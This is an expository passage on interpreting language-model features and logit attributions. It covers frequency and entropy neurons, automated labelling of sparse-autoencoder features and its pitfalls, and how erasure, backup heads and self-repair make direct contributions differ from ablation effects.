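Some parts of a model serve a purpose when they shift the logits of rare tokens as a group. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. They studied Pythia-410M, whose training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurs. When this model is uncertain, its predictions move closer to the tokens' overall frequencies.

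To identify these neurons, the researchers replaced each final-layer neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the loss. They then repeated the test with the logits held fixed along the frequency direction. This removed much of the effect for some neurons, which showed that those neurons affected the loss largely through token frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B.

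Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Surprisingly, this brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

If λ is the strength of such a shift, it multiplies each token's probability by the token's frequency to the power λ, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With λ = −0.1, a token with a frequency of 4 in 100 million gains a factor of about 4 relative to one with a frequency of 4%. The rare token is at the top of the list, but its probability remains negligible. A word with a frequency of 0.04% gains a factor of only 1.6 over the common token, but this can change the prediction if both are plausible. A list of the ten highest-scoring tokens therefore doesn't show the neuron's practical effect. The effect would appear as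 a sloping line in a plot of all the neuron's scores against log frequency.

### Neurons that change confidence

A list can also consist of rare tokens because the unembedding maps a component's output to nearly zero. Stolfo and colleagues found final-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small, called entropy neurons, that have large output weights but little direct effect on any logit. They resemble the confidence neurons of GPT-2 Medium, which act through the final normalization.

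To see where entropy neurons send their output, the researchers used singular value decomposition to rank the 768 directions of GPT-2 small's residual stream by how strongly the unembedding reads them. The strength drops sharply to almost zero for about the last dozen directions, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these. Their output makes the final state longer, which increases the normalization scale σ and shrinks every gap between logits without changing the order of the tokens. If σ rises by 25%, a gap of 4 becomes 3.2, and the odds of one token over the other fall from about 55 to 1 to about 25 to 1.

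Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting σ change and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing σ made no significant difference. For the entropy neurons, the change in σ accounted for about 80% of the effect on the loss in GPT-2 small, Llama-2-7B and Phi-2, and 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Direct logit attribution misses this part of the effect because it holds σ fixed.

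The neurons hedge against confident mistakes. One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. The neuron is especially active in repeated text, where the model can copy what came before. Limiting its activation there reduced the entropy of the predictions (how spread out they are) by up to 70%.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found the same mechanism in sparse autoencoder features. At layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, about 0.4% of features were noticeably aligned with the ten directions that the unembedding weights least. Three quarters of these fired on more than a tenth of all tokens, and they typically promoted under-trained tokens with no visible theme.

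Some of them still had a clear function. Removing feature 14325 changed prediction entropy far more than removing randomly chosen features did, and much of the change disappeared when the researchers froze σ. Other features in the group had almost no effect on entropy. A list of under-trained tokens therefore doesn't show whether a feature is useless or regulates the model's confidence.

### Comparing the remedies

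The table uses the astronomy feature to show what the usual corrections do. It adds the common word "the", with the unembedding vector (2, 0), and treats the resulting four tokens as the whole vocabulary.

| Token | Dot product | Mean vector subtracted | Cosine | First axis removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "telescope" | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| "the" | −0.60 | −1.01 | −0.83 | 0.00 |
| Unseen token A | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
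| Unseen token B | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.77 | −0.06 |

**Subtracting the mean unembedding vector** shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the tokens' order, but it makes contributions easier to compare across prompts. In Apollo Research's data, another GPT-2 direction contributes +13.1 to "sha" and −16.4 to "otom" at one position, and +5.9 and −23.7 at another. The second pair is much lower, but the gap between the tokens is almost the same, at 29.5 and 29.6.

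**Using the cosine** divides each score by the length of the token's vector. This removes tokens that rank highly only because their vectors are long. It doesn't help when rare tokens point in the same direction, and it can move tokens with very short vectors up the list. It also discards information, because a token with a longer vector receives a larger contribution.

**Removing the shared direction** puts "telescope" first, but in a real model we have to estimate that direction, for example from tokens known to be unused. Land and Bartolo tried subtracting the mean vector or removing the direction of greatest variation when searching for under-trained tokens. Neither consistently improved detection, so neither is a dependable estimate of the shared direction. Removing the shared direction would also hide a feature whose real function is to shift rare tokens.

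**Filtering by corpus frequency** is easy to explain, but the right corpus is often unavailable. A web sample will undercount code identifiers for a model trained on code. A small sample also can't separate rare tokens from untrained ones. A token with a frequency of one in a hundred million would probably be absent from a sample of 10 million tokens, but would appear about 100,000 times in 10 trillion tokens of training data.

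**Weighting by the model's probabilities** measures what matters on a particular prompt. For small contributions, the change in a token's probability is approximately:

change in pₜ ≈ pₜ × (cₜ − c̄)

Here c̄ is the average contribution over the vocabulary, weighted by probability. Rare tokens drop out unless the prompt makes them plausible. However, the result depends on the prompts chosen. It also understates the effect of a feature that greatly changes an unlikely token's probability, because the formula uses the probability before the change.

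**Reading logit differences between plausible tokens** leaves rare tokens out of the comparison. This is usually the best choice for explaining one prediction, but it can't reveal an effect on a token that nobody thought to compare.

For a list based on weights alone, it is safer to show the original ranking beside one with the shared direction removed. It also helps to compare each rare token with others of similar frequency. If a feature raises all their logits by about 3, the cause is probably the shared direction or a frequency effect. If it raises one by 3 and the rest by 0.1, that token is worth examining.

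### When a rare token is the signal

Names and code identifiers are often rare in general but likely in a particular context. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", which refers to an icon library. When they asked a model about it, the model described a fort-building game, but it answered correctly when the name contained a space. A feature that promotes this token in web development code would be informative, but a frequency filter would hide it.

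Odd tokens can also share a spelling pattern. Sun and colleagues found 114 features at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B that raise or lower tokens with the same first character. The list for the letter R includes what look like stray fragments, such as "RI", "rb" and "getR", but 98 of the 100 tokens that the feature affects most begin with that letter. Removing short or rare tokens would remove much of the evidence for the pattern.

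Strange tokens are not always under-trained. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* found groups of ethically concerning words along some of the strongest directions in the output matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and attributed them to over-represented training text. A frequency filter would keep these tokens, and a feature that promotes them may substantially affect the output.

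## Reading the texts on which a feature fires most strongly

A promoted-token list comes from a feature's decoder vector, so it doesn't show where the feature fires. To find that out, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and read the passages where the feature fires most strongly. Most automatic feature labels come from these top-activating texts. They can be a good guide to features near the output but are often misleading elsewhere.

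### How researchers write and score a label

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a procedure that gives most of the work to other language models:

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the model in pieces of 256 tokens, and record the activations of every feature.
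2. For each feature, choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it fires, and mark the tokens on which it does.
3. Ask a language model (they used Llama 3.1 70B) for a short description of what the excerpts have in common.
4. Give the description to a language model with new excerpts, and measure how well it predicts where the feature fires.

They put the cost of labelling at $200 per million features. Researchers still use the same method with newer models. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 label features of a Qwen3 model using both the texts that activated them and their effects on the logits.

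There are several ways to do step 4. In simulation, the scoring model predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In detection, it only predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, it is given excerpts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature fires. A label that identifies the right word but ignores its context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

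The research group EleutherAI illustrates two kinds of labeling error with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Random texts on which the feature is inactive rarely show that the first label is too broad, because few of them contain "stop".

Test sets also contain a much higher share of active texts than a real corpus does. Suppose a label fits 90% of active excerpts and 10% of inactive ones. On a test set split evenly between the two, its accuracy is 90%. In a corpus where only one excerpt in a thousand activates the feature, fewer than 1% of the excerpts that fit the label will be active.

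The score of a single label also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two models, then changed one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that the same features score well every time, and a value near 0 means that they do not. The table shows their results for Pythia-160M:

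| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The random sample of activating texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Rewording a label made little difference except in fuzzing, but a new sample of texts from the same corpus changed most of the ranking. Reliability is also low when all features have similar scores, so these values do not mean that the labels are worthless. Averages were steadier, with the mean detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. An average over hundreds of features is therefore more reliable evidence about a dictionary than a single score is about one feature.

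### Why the strongest activations matter most

A feature's direct contribution to a logit is proportional to its activation, so its effect on the odds between two tokens grows exponentially. Suppose that at an activation of 1, a feature adds about 1.1 to the logit difference between two tokens, which triples the odds of the first relative to the second. At an activation of 5, it adds about 5.5, which multiplies the odds by 3⁵ = 243. At an activation of 0.2, it multiplies them by only about 1.25.

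A label that fits a feature's strong activations but not its weak ones may still describe nearly all of the feature's direct effect on any single prediction. Weak activations may also be partly interference from similar features.

This argument covers only the direct effect, with the normalization scale held fixed, so it applies mainly to features in the last layers. Earlier features act mostly by changing what later layers compute, and those changes may not grow in the same way. Weak activations are usually much more common than strong ones, so their combined effect over a corpus can be large.

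This way of reading worked well in an early example, the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023. Its strong activations were almost all on Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu, and other text was common only among the weak ones. Arabic text accounted for most of the feature's total activation. The feature still helped to predict Arabic text at about half the activation of the strongest examples, though less strongly.

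Examining all the activations also showed that the feature missed some Arabic text. It did not fire on the common prefix "ال" ("the"), but a different Arabic feature did. When a character was split into two tokens, the feature typically fired only on the second. Its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with a measure of whether the text was in Arabic script. The label "Arabic script" is therefore a good description of where the feature fires, but many Arabic tokens do not activate it.

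This pattern also explains why the feature promotes the bytes that begin Arabic characters. When it fires on the last byte of one character, the first byte of another is likely to come next.

This was an easy case. Software can recognize Arabic script from its characters, and the researchers chose the feature partly for that reason. Their model also had only one layer.

To check more typical features, one member of the team rated samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples came from 11 equal intervals of the activation range. Strong activations fitted the proposed explanations better than weak ones. In a separate test, Claude used labels written from activating texts to predict which tokens a feature or neuron promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. In this one-layer model, the texts that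 activated a feature usually agreed with the tokens it promoted.

### When the top examples mislead

A theme in the texts on which a feature fires most strongly can be absent from those on which it fires more weakly. When EleutherAI tested labels for GPT-2 features on texts from the whole activation range, labels written only from the top examples did worse than labels written from a broad sample. But Paulo and colleagues found that sampling evenly from every tenth of the range sometimes produces a label too vague to be useful. Reading the top examples and the broad sample separately is therefore worthwhile.

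The theme can also change with the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

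Each corpus suggested a clear interpretation, but the three interpretations were incompatible. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four corpora. They then compared neurons with random directions by showing two people the ten highest-scoring sentences for each. Both people saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons, 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, and 14% of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences.

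Shi and colleagues point out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. With samples this small, the first two percentages are uncertain by roughly 15 points each, but both are far above 14%.

This probably happens because similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Different corpora also occupy different regions of the space. The problem should be milder for a sparse feature, which is inactive on most texts, but its top ten examples can still come from a single cluster, especially in a small corpus.

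### What random baselines show

Sparse autoencoders need a similar control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the randomized models. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), but the random version scored lower in the smallest (70 million).

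A random network can produce features that are easy to label because it still treats each token consistently. If a feature fires on one word, a label naming that word will predict the feature's activations well. To confirm that consistency mattered, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the labels' scores fell almost to chance.

They also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in the random models still responded to little more than a single word each. Bricken and colleagues had found something similar in a one-layer model with shuffled weights, where many features responded to single tokens and the researchers could not interpret most of the others. A high score therefore shows that a label predicts when a feature fires, but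 not that the model learned the feature or uses it.

A further problem for attribution is that a direct contribution depends on the decoder vector, which none of the scores based on firing involve. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while restricting parts of them to random values. In one version, every decoder vector had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

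They labelled each feature from up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly, then tested the label on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 that did not. The average accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder.

However, these decoder vectors were not fully random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a new direction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.6 is almost 30 times the standard deviation expected by chance. The encoder, which determines when a feature fires, was also trained without restriction. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. So good labels seem to require a learned firing pattern in most cases, but they provide little evidence about the decoder.

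### Features that fire almost everywhere

Top-activating texts are least useful for features that fire very often. Sun and colleagues studied features of Gemma-2-2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. The top-activating texts for these features can be about anything, because the features respond to the token's position.

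For other features, the theme appears to depend on the text. Features 7541 and 2009 in layer 12, for example, have nearly opposite directions. In one document, one of them fired on facts about a casino and the other on a search for a buyer. In a second document, they separated text about healthcare from text about a press conference.

The researchers tested this by strengthening one feature or the other while the model continued a text. A second model judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled. It found 4.3% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71.1% when they came from other texts. Combining top examples from a whole corpus would mix these local themes, and any label based on the mixture would be wrong for most texts.

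When the researchers removed the directions that the frequent features span and trained a new autoencoder, almost no frequent features appeared, so these features are not just accidents of training the dictionary. But they could explain fewer than half of the frequent features they found, so a frequent feature with no visible theme may still have a function.

### Features that detect input and features that prepare output

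The activating texts and the promoted tokens can suggest different themes even when both are correct. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give an example from Gemma-2 in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Feature 9508 in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", and its promoted tokens are forms of that word. But when the researchers greatly increased its activation, the model repeated "school". The feature seems to record that "primary" is in the input, and later layers then predict what usually follows it.

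Feature 8827 in layer 22 promotes forms of "hair", but none of the tokens on which it fires most strongly are among those it promotes. Increasing its activation by a suitable amount led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Someone reading only the activating tokens could easily miss what this feature does.

To separate the two kinds, Arad and colleagues defined two scores. The input score takes the most strongly activating token from each of up to 100 texts and measures how many of these tokens are among the feature's 20 most promoted. The output score measures what happens to those 20 promoted tokens when the feature is amplified after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". For the promoted token that ranks highest in the model's prediction, with rank r, probability p and a vocabulary of V tokens, it uses:

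P = (1 − r / V) × p

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it.

The researchers sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low in the middle layers, and few features scored highly on both.

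The high input scores in Gemma's early layers may depend on its tied embeddings, as may the coherent token lists in those layers. A similar feature in an untied model could have a low input score.

Output scores can help select features for steering. In texts generated with an amplified feature, the average number of promoted tokens rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 when the researchers kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9. This evidence is partly circular, because the selection and the test are both based on the same promoted tokens.

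AxBench, a separate benchmark, gives more independent evidence. It rates whether steered text expresses a concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 changed the combined rating as follows:

| Layer of Gemma-2-9B | Earlier published result | Same features, no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

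Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured against earlier published results. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the rating rose by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The two runs do not cover exactly the same tasks, because the filter also removes concepts whose features fail it. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored about 1.07.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods and tasks and found that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are often not the best for producing it.

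### Describing a feature by its output

Some features are hard to describe from the texts on which they fire but easy to describe from the tokens they promote. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, which is a complicated property of the preceding text. Its label had a detection score of only 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. EleutherAI describes a feature in a Pythia model that fires on an apparently random mixture of function words and punctuation. The tokens it promotes most are "her", "she", "herself" and other forms of the same pronoun.

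Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of information for labeling features. The first was the usual set of activating texts, and the second was the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, computed from the weights. The third was the tokens whose logits changed most when they amplified the feature on 32 random prompts, which also includes effects through later layers.

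Each label was tested in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, the model being studied generated one set of texts with the feature amplified and one with each of two random features amplified. A judge had to pick the feature's set using the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

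Labels from activating texts did better on the input test, and labels from either kind of output information did better on the output test. The gaps were often large, up to 15–30%. Combining the sources usually gave the best results on both tests, and in Gemma-2 it improved on the best single source by 6–10%.

The researchers also compared labels from activating texts and promoted tokens by hand, using 100 features for which both labels had passed both tests:

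- In 41% of cases, the two labels were similar.
- In 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".
- In another 23%, the promoted tokens expressed a broader version of the theme in the texts.
- In the remaining 13%, there was no clear connection.

Agreement is probably lower among features in general, because this sample excluded every feature with a label that failed a test. But the last group shows that two labels can each predict something real about a feature without sharing a theme.

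The tokens a feature promotes can also help to find texts that activate it. Some features appear "dead" because they never fire on the chosen corpus, but this can reflect the corpus more than the feature. For one large Gemma-2-9B dictionary, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never fired on a 10-million-token sample of web text, but only 1% never fired on text closer to the dictionary's training data.

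Gur-Arieh and colleagues built test prompts from the tokens that 1,850 apparently dead features in Gemma-2-2B promote and suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLPs. Most of the successful prompts contained only one token after the beginning-of-text marker. Such short inputs are unusual, so the results show that these features can fire, but not that they matter in ordinary text.

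### Testing a label before relying on it

A simple first test of a label is to write new sentences that fit it and see whether the feature fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled "third-person singular verbs" that did not fire on sentences written to fit that label. It fired on one such verb, "Hates", in film titles, so the label was much too broad.

Comparing similar features can reveal errors that scoring each one separately misses. In *DECODE* (2026), an evaluator compared a feature that fired on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford" with another that fired only on "state". Each label was accurate on its own, but the comparison showed that the first feature covered words beginning with "sta" except "state". The first feature's top examples alone would not reveal this arbitrary exception.

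Recent tests include harder cases of this kind. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) takes active texts from four equal bands of the activation range. Half of its inactive texts are ones on which the feature almost fired. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds inactive texts on which a feature with a similar decoder vector fires. It also tests labels on different texts from those used to write them, and has two language models test each other's labels.

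The table lists the conditions under which top-activating texts are a reliable guide to what a feature does, with a check for each:

| Condition | Check | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The theme continues at lower activations | Read samples from several equal bands between zero and the maximum | Only the top band fits the label |
| The theme does not depend on the corpus | Repeat with a different kind of text, including any other language or script the label should cover | A different theme appears, or the feature stops firing |
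| The label is precise | Test near misses and texts that activate similar features | The label predicts firing where there is none |
| The feature has one stable theme | Measure how often it fires, and compare its theme across documents | It fires on more than a tenth of tokens, or its theme changes |
| The score reflects something the model learned | Run the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights | The random copy scores about as well |
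| The theme describes the output as well as the input | Compare it with the promoted tokens, after checking that they stand out from a random direction's | The promoted tokens have another theme, so the feature needs a separate output label |
| The effect on the output is mostly direct | Check whether the feature is in one of the last layers | It is in an early or middle layer, where a strong activation need not mean a large direct effect |

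## Checking by intervention whether a contribution matters

A feature can make a large contribution to a logit and still have no effect on the prediction, even though the contributions correctly add up to the logit. It is a mistake to treat the contribution as the feature's effect, because that assumes that whatever the feature writes to the residual stream stays there and that removing the feature would change nothing else. Researchers test these assumptions by changing the feature while the model runs and measuring what happens to the output.

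### Direct and total effects

Ablating a feature lets every later layer respond to its absence. The resulting change in the score S, which can be a logit or a logit difference, is the feature's total effect:

total effect = S in the normal run − S after ablation

Setting the feature to zero removes its own contribution c, but the contributions of later components may change too. If r is the sum of those changes, including any that come from a new normalization scale, then:

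total effect = c − r

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of an attention head that contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components must have made up the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. The difference between the contribution and the drop can also be negative. This happens when later layers relied on the component and do worse without it, so removing it lowers the logit by more than it contributed.

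In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared direct logit attribution with ablation in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model completing factual statements. For most prompts and layers, ablation gave the smaller effect. They had expected it to give the larger one, because ablation removes a layer's contribution and can also disrupt later layers. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

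### Erasure

One reason for the mismatch is erasure, in which a component deletes what earlier ones wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components might do this to free up space. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024) found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer research model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

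They tracked how much of a component's output b was still present in a later state h:

projection ratio = (h · b) / (b · b)

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the attention step of the third layer, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the direction opposite to the early head's output, together removing a median of 90.7% of it across 300 random texts.

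The six heads might have written in that direction for reasons unrelated to the early head. To check, the researchers subtracted the early head's output from the input that determines what the six heads copy, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to the early head.

To measure how this affects attribution, the researchers took the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 texts and computed the early head's contribution to their logit difference. They did the same for the part of the six heads' output that depended on the early head. The two sets of contributions had a correlation of −0.70. For each unit of logit difference that the early head appeared to add, the erasing heads removed 0.61 on average. Both contributions belong in the sum, but someone who looks only at the early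 head will overestimate its influence.

Janiak and colleagues then built prompts to show how convincing the error can be. They picked four tokens whose unembedding vectors point in a similar direction to the early head's output, and wrote a prompt for each in which that token is the natural next word:

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
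| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| The start of a method in a Python class | two underscores | "get" | 3.02 |
| A sentence about a Seventh-day Adventist church | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

In each case, the early head seemed to favour the right answer, but its contribution stayed the same when the researchers fed it unrelated text. It favoured "bottom" over "top" whether or not the text mentioned a cupboard. In the same test, the contributions of the four other heads that contributed most to each prediction changed greatly.

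The unchanged contribution shows that the head did not use the prompt to find the answer. A constant push towards "bottom" could still reach the output, so this result alone does not show that the contribution was erased. The evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios. All of this evidence is from one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues do not establish how common the pattern is elsewhere.

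The projection ratio also works for a feature, with fᵢdᵢ as b. A falling ratio is a warning sign, but other features that write in overlapping directions can raise or lower the ratio by coincidence.

### Components that oppose a prediction

Some components respond to what the model is about to predict. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studies one such component, an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. Removing everything the head does except this mechanism preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

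This head is one of the two that lower the correct name's logit in sentences about Mary and John. Both respond to the three heads that copy the name. Removing the copying heads leaves these two with less to suppress, so their negative contributions shrink and the correct name recovers some of its lead. McDougall and colleagues found that this effect accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the task.

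Individual neurons can also compensate for a removed head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found many such neurons in the last MLP of Pythia-160M, but different ones were active on different texts. For one head, they listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token, and no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists.

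Some attribution methods miss such components by design. The one in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) overlooks the heads that oppose the correct name.

### Backups and self-repair

The rest of the compensation in the Mary-and-John task comes mainly from backup heads, which contribute little in a normal run and much more when the copying heads are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three copying heads reduced the correct name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

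Erasure and backup can give identical measurements. In both rows of the following table, which adapts a toy model by McGrath and colleagues, a feature contributes 3 and its total effect is zero:

| | Later component, normal run | Later component, feature removed | Score in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | +3 | 3 |

If a later component erases the feature's contribution, that contribution never helps the prediction. The later component may instead be a backup, which would supply the score if the feature were removed, while the feature supplies all of it in the normal run. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the later component's contributions with and without the feature.

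McGrath and colleagues found that after they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit lowered it less. At the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and could teach it to tolerate damage. The self-repair must therefore have another cause.

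Compensation is also hard to predict on a single prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several models on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of this compensation comes from a fall in the normalization scale σ, as in the worked example with the city feature, and involves no later component. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this fall restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call the figure rough.

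Removing more components can increase compensation. In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve earlier text, one at a time. The backup response grew with each removal, while copy suppression fell almost to zero.

### Does anything switch on?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that compensate for an ablation follow the same rule before and after it. On this account, "backup" components do not detect a failure and take over, as the name suggests.

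They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations gradually from their normal values to those for the partner statement, and measured how much other neurons and directions supported the right answer. A component that switches on would stay flat and then rise. Instead, the responses were close to straight lines:

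support = b + g × λ

Here λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the main neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they have the partner's values. The numbers b and g are fixed for each component and type of statement. If g is negative, the component gives more support as the main signal weakens.

A component with b = 2 and g = −2 gives no support in the normal run and 2 units when the signal is gone. It would look like a dormant backup, even though it follows the same rule in both cases.

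Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the responses at two settings in between, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. In GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach showed the same linear response, all with negative slopes. However, the researchers chose the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsity, and both tasks are narrow. Rushing and Nanda, who looked at ordinary text, thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. The linear responses are good evidence against a sudden switch in the components that show them, but they don't rule one out in other components.

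A feature's contribution measures what it added in the actual run, while an ablation measures how the output would change without it, and neither number is the feature's true importance. For example, if three heads supply a name and eight others would supply it if those three were ablated, the three heads did produce the answer, but the model would have produced it without them.

### When the largest contributions are the wrong ones

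Self-repair can change the ranking of features by shrinking some effects more than others. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes such a case. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B at layer 37 of 62, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model reported an injected thought in a moderate share of trials with an injection and in no trials without one.

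To find the cause, they computed each transcoder feature's contribution to the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" in the layers after the injection. They took the 200 features that most favoured "Yes" and the 200 that most favoured "No", and tested both groups on 100 concepts. They ablated each feature by resetting it to the activation it has without the injection.

Resetting the 200 "Yes" features had no measurable effect on how often the model detected the injection. Resetting the "No" features, which numbered fewer than 200, cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

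Resetting the "No" features made "Yes" less likely because the injection had already suppressed them, and resetting turned them back on. These features act as gates that produce a "No" by default. One of the most important fires on text that comes just before an emphatic "no". When the model detects an injection, earlier features have suppressed these gates. Copying the gates' suppressed activations into runs without an injection made the model report one in up to 25.1% of trials, while copying the "Yes" features' activations had almost no effect.

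A contribution from a single run can hide this kind of cause. Suppose a gate contributes −4 to the logit difference without an injection and −0.5 with one. Its contribution looks minor in the second run, but the change of 3.5 may allow a "Yes". A feature that contributes +2 in both runs would rank higher in the second run and explain none of the change. To explain why two runs differ, one should compare contributions between them.

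That may not be the whole explanation here, because the injection did activate some of the "Yes" features. The measure of success was also coarse, because a judge model classified each full response and a feature could shift the logits a little without changing any verdict. The attribution was still of some use, since the gates came from the negative end of the same ranking, but it didn't show which end mattered.

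### One feature, different effects

A feature's direct contributions to the logits of different tokens keep the same proportions on every prompt, because only its activation and σ change. If the feature affected the logits only through these contributions, removing it would move them in the same direction every time, apart from the effect of changes in σ.

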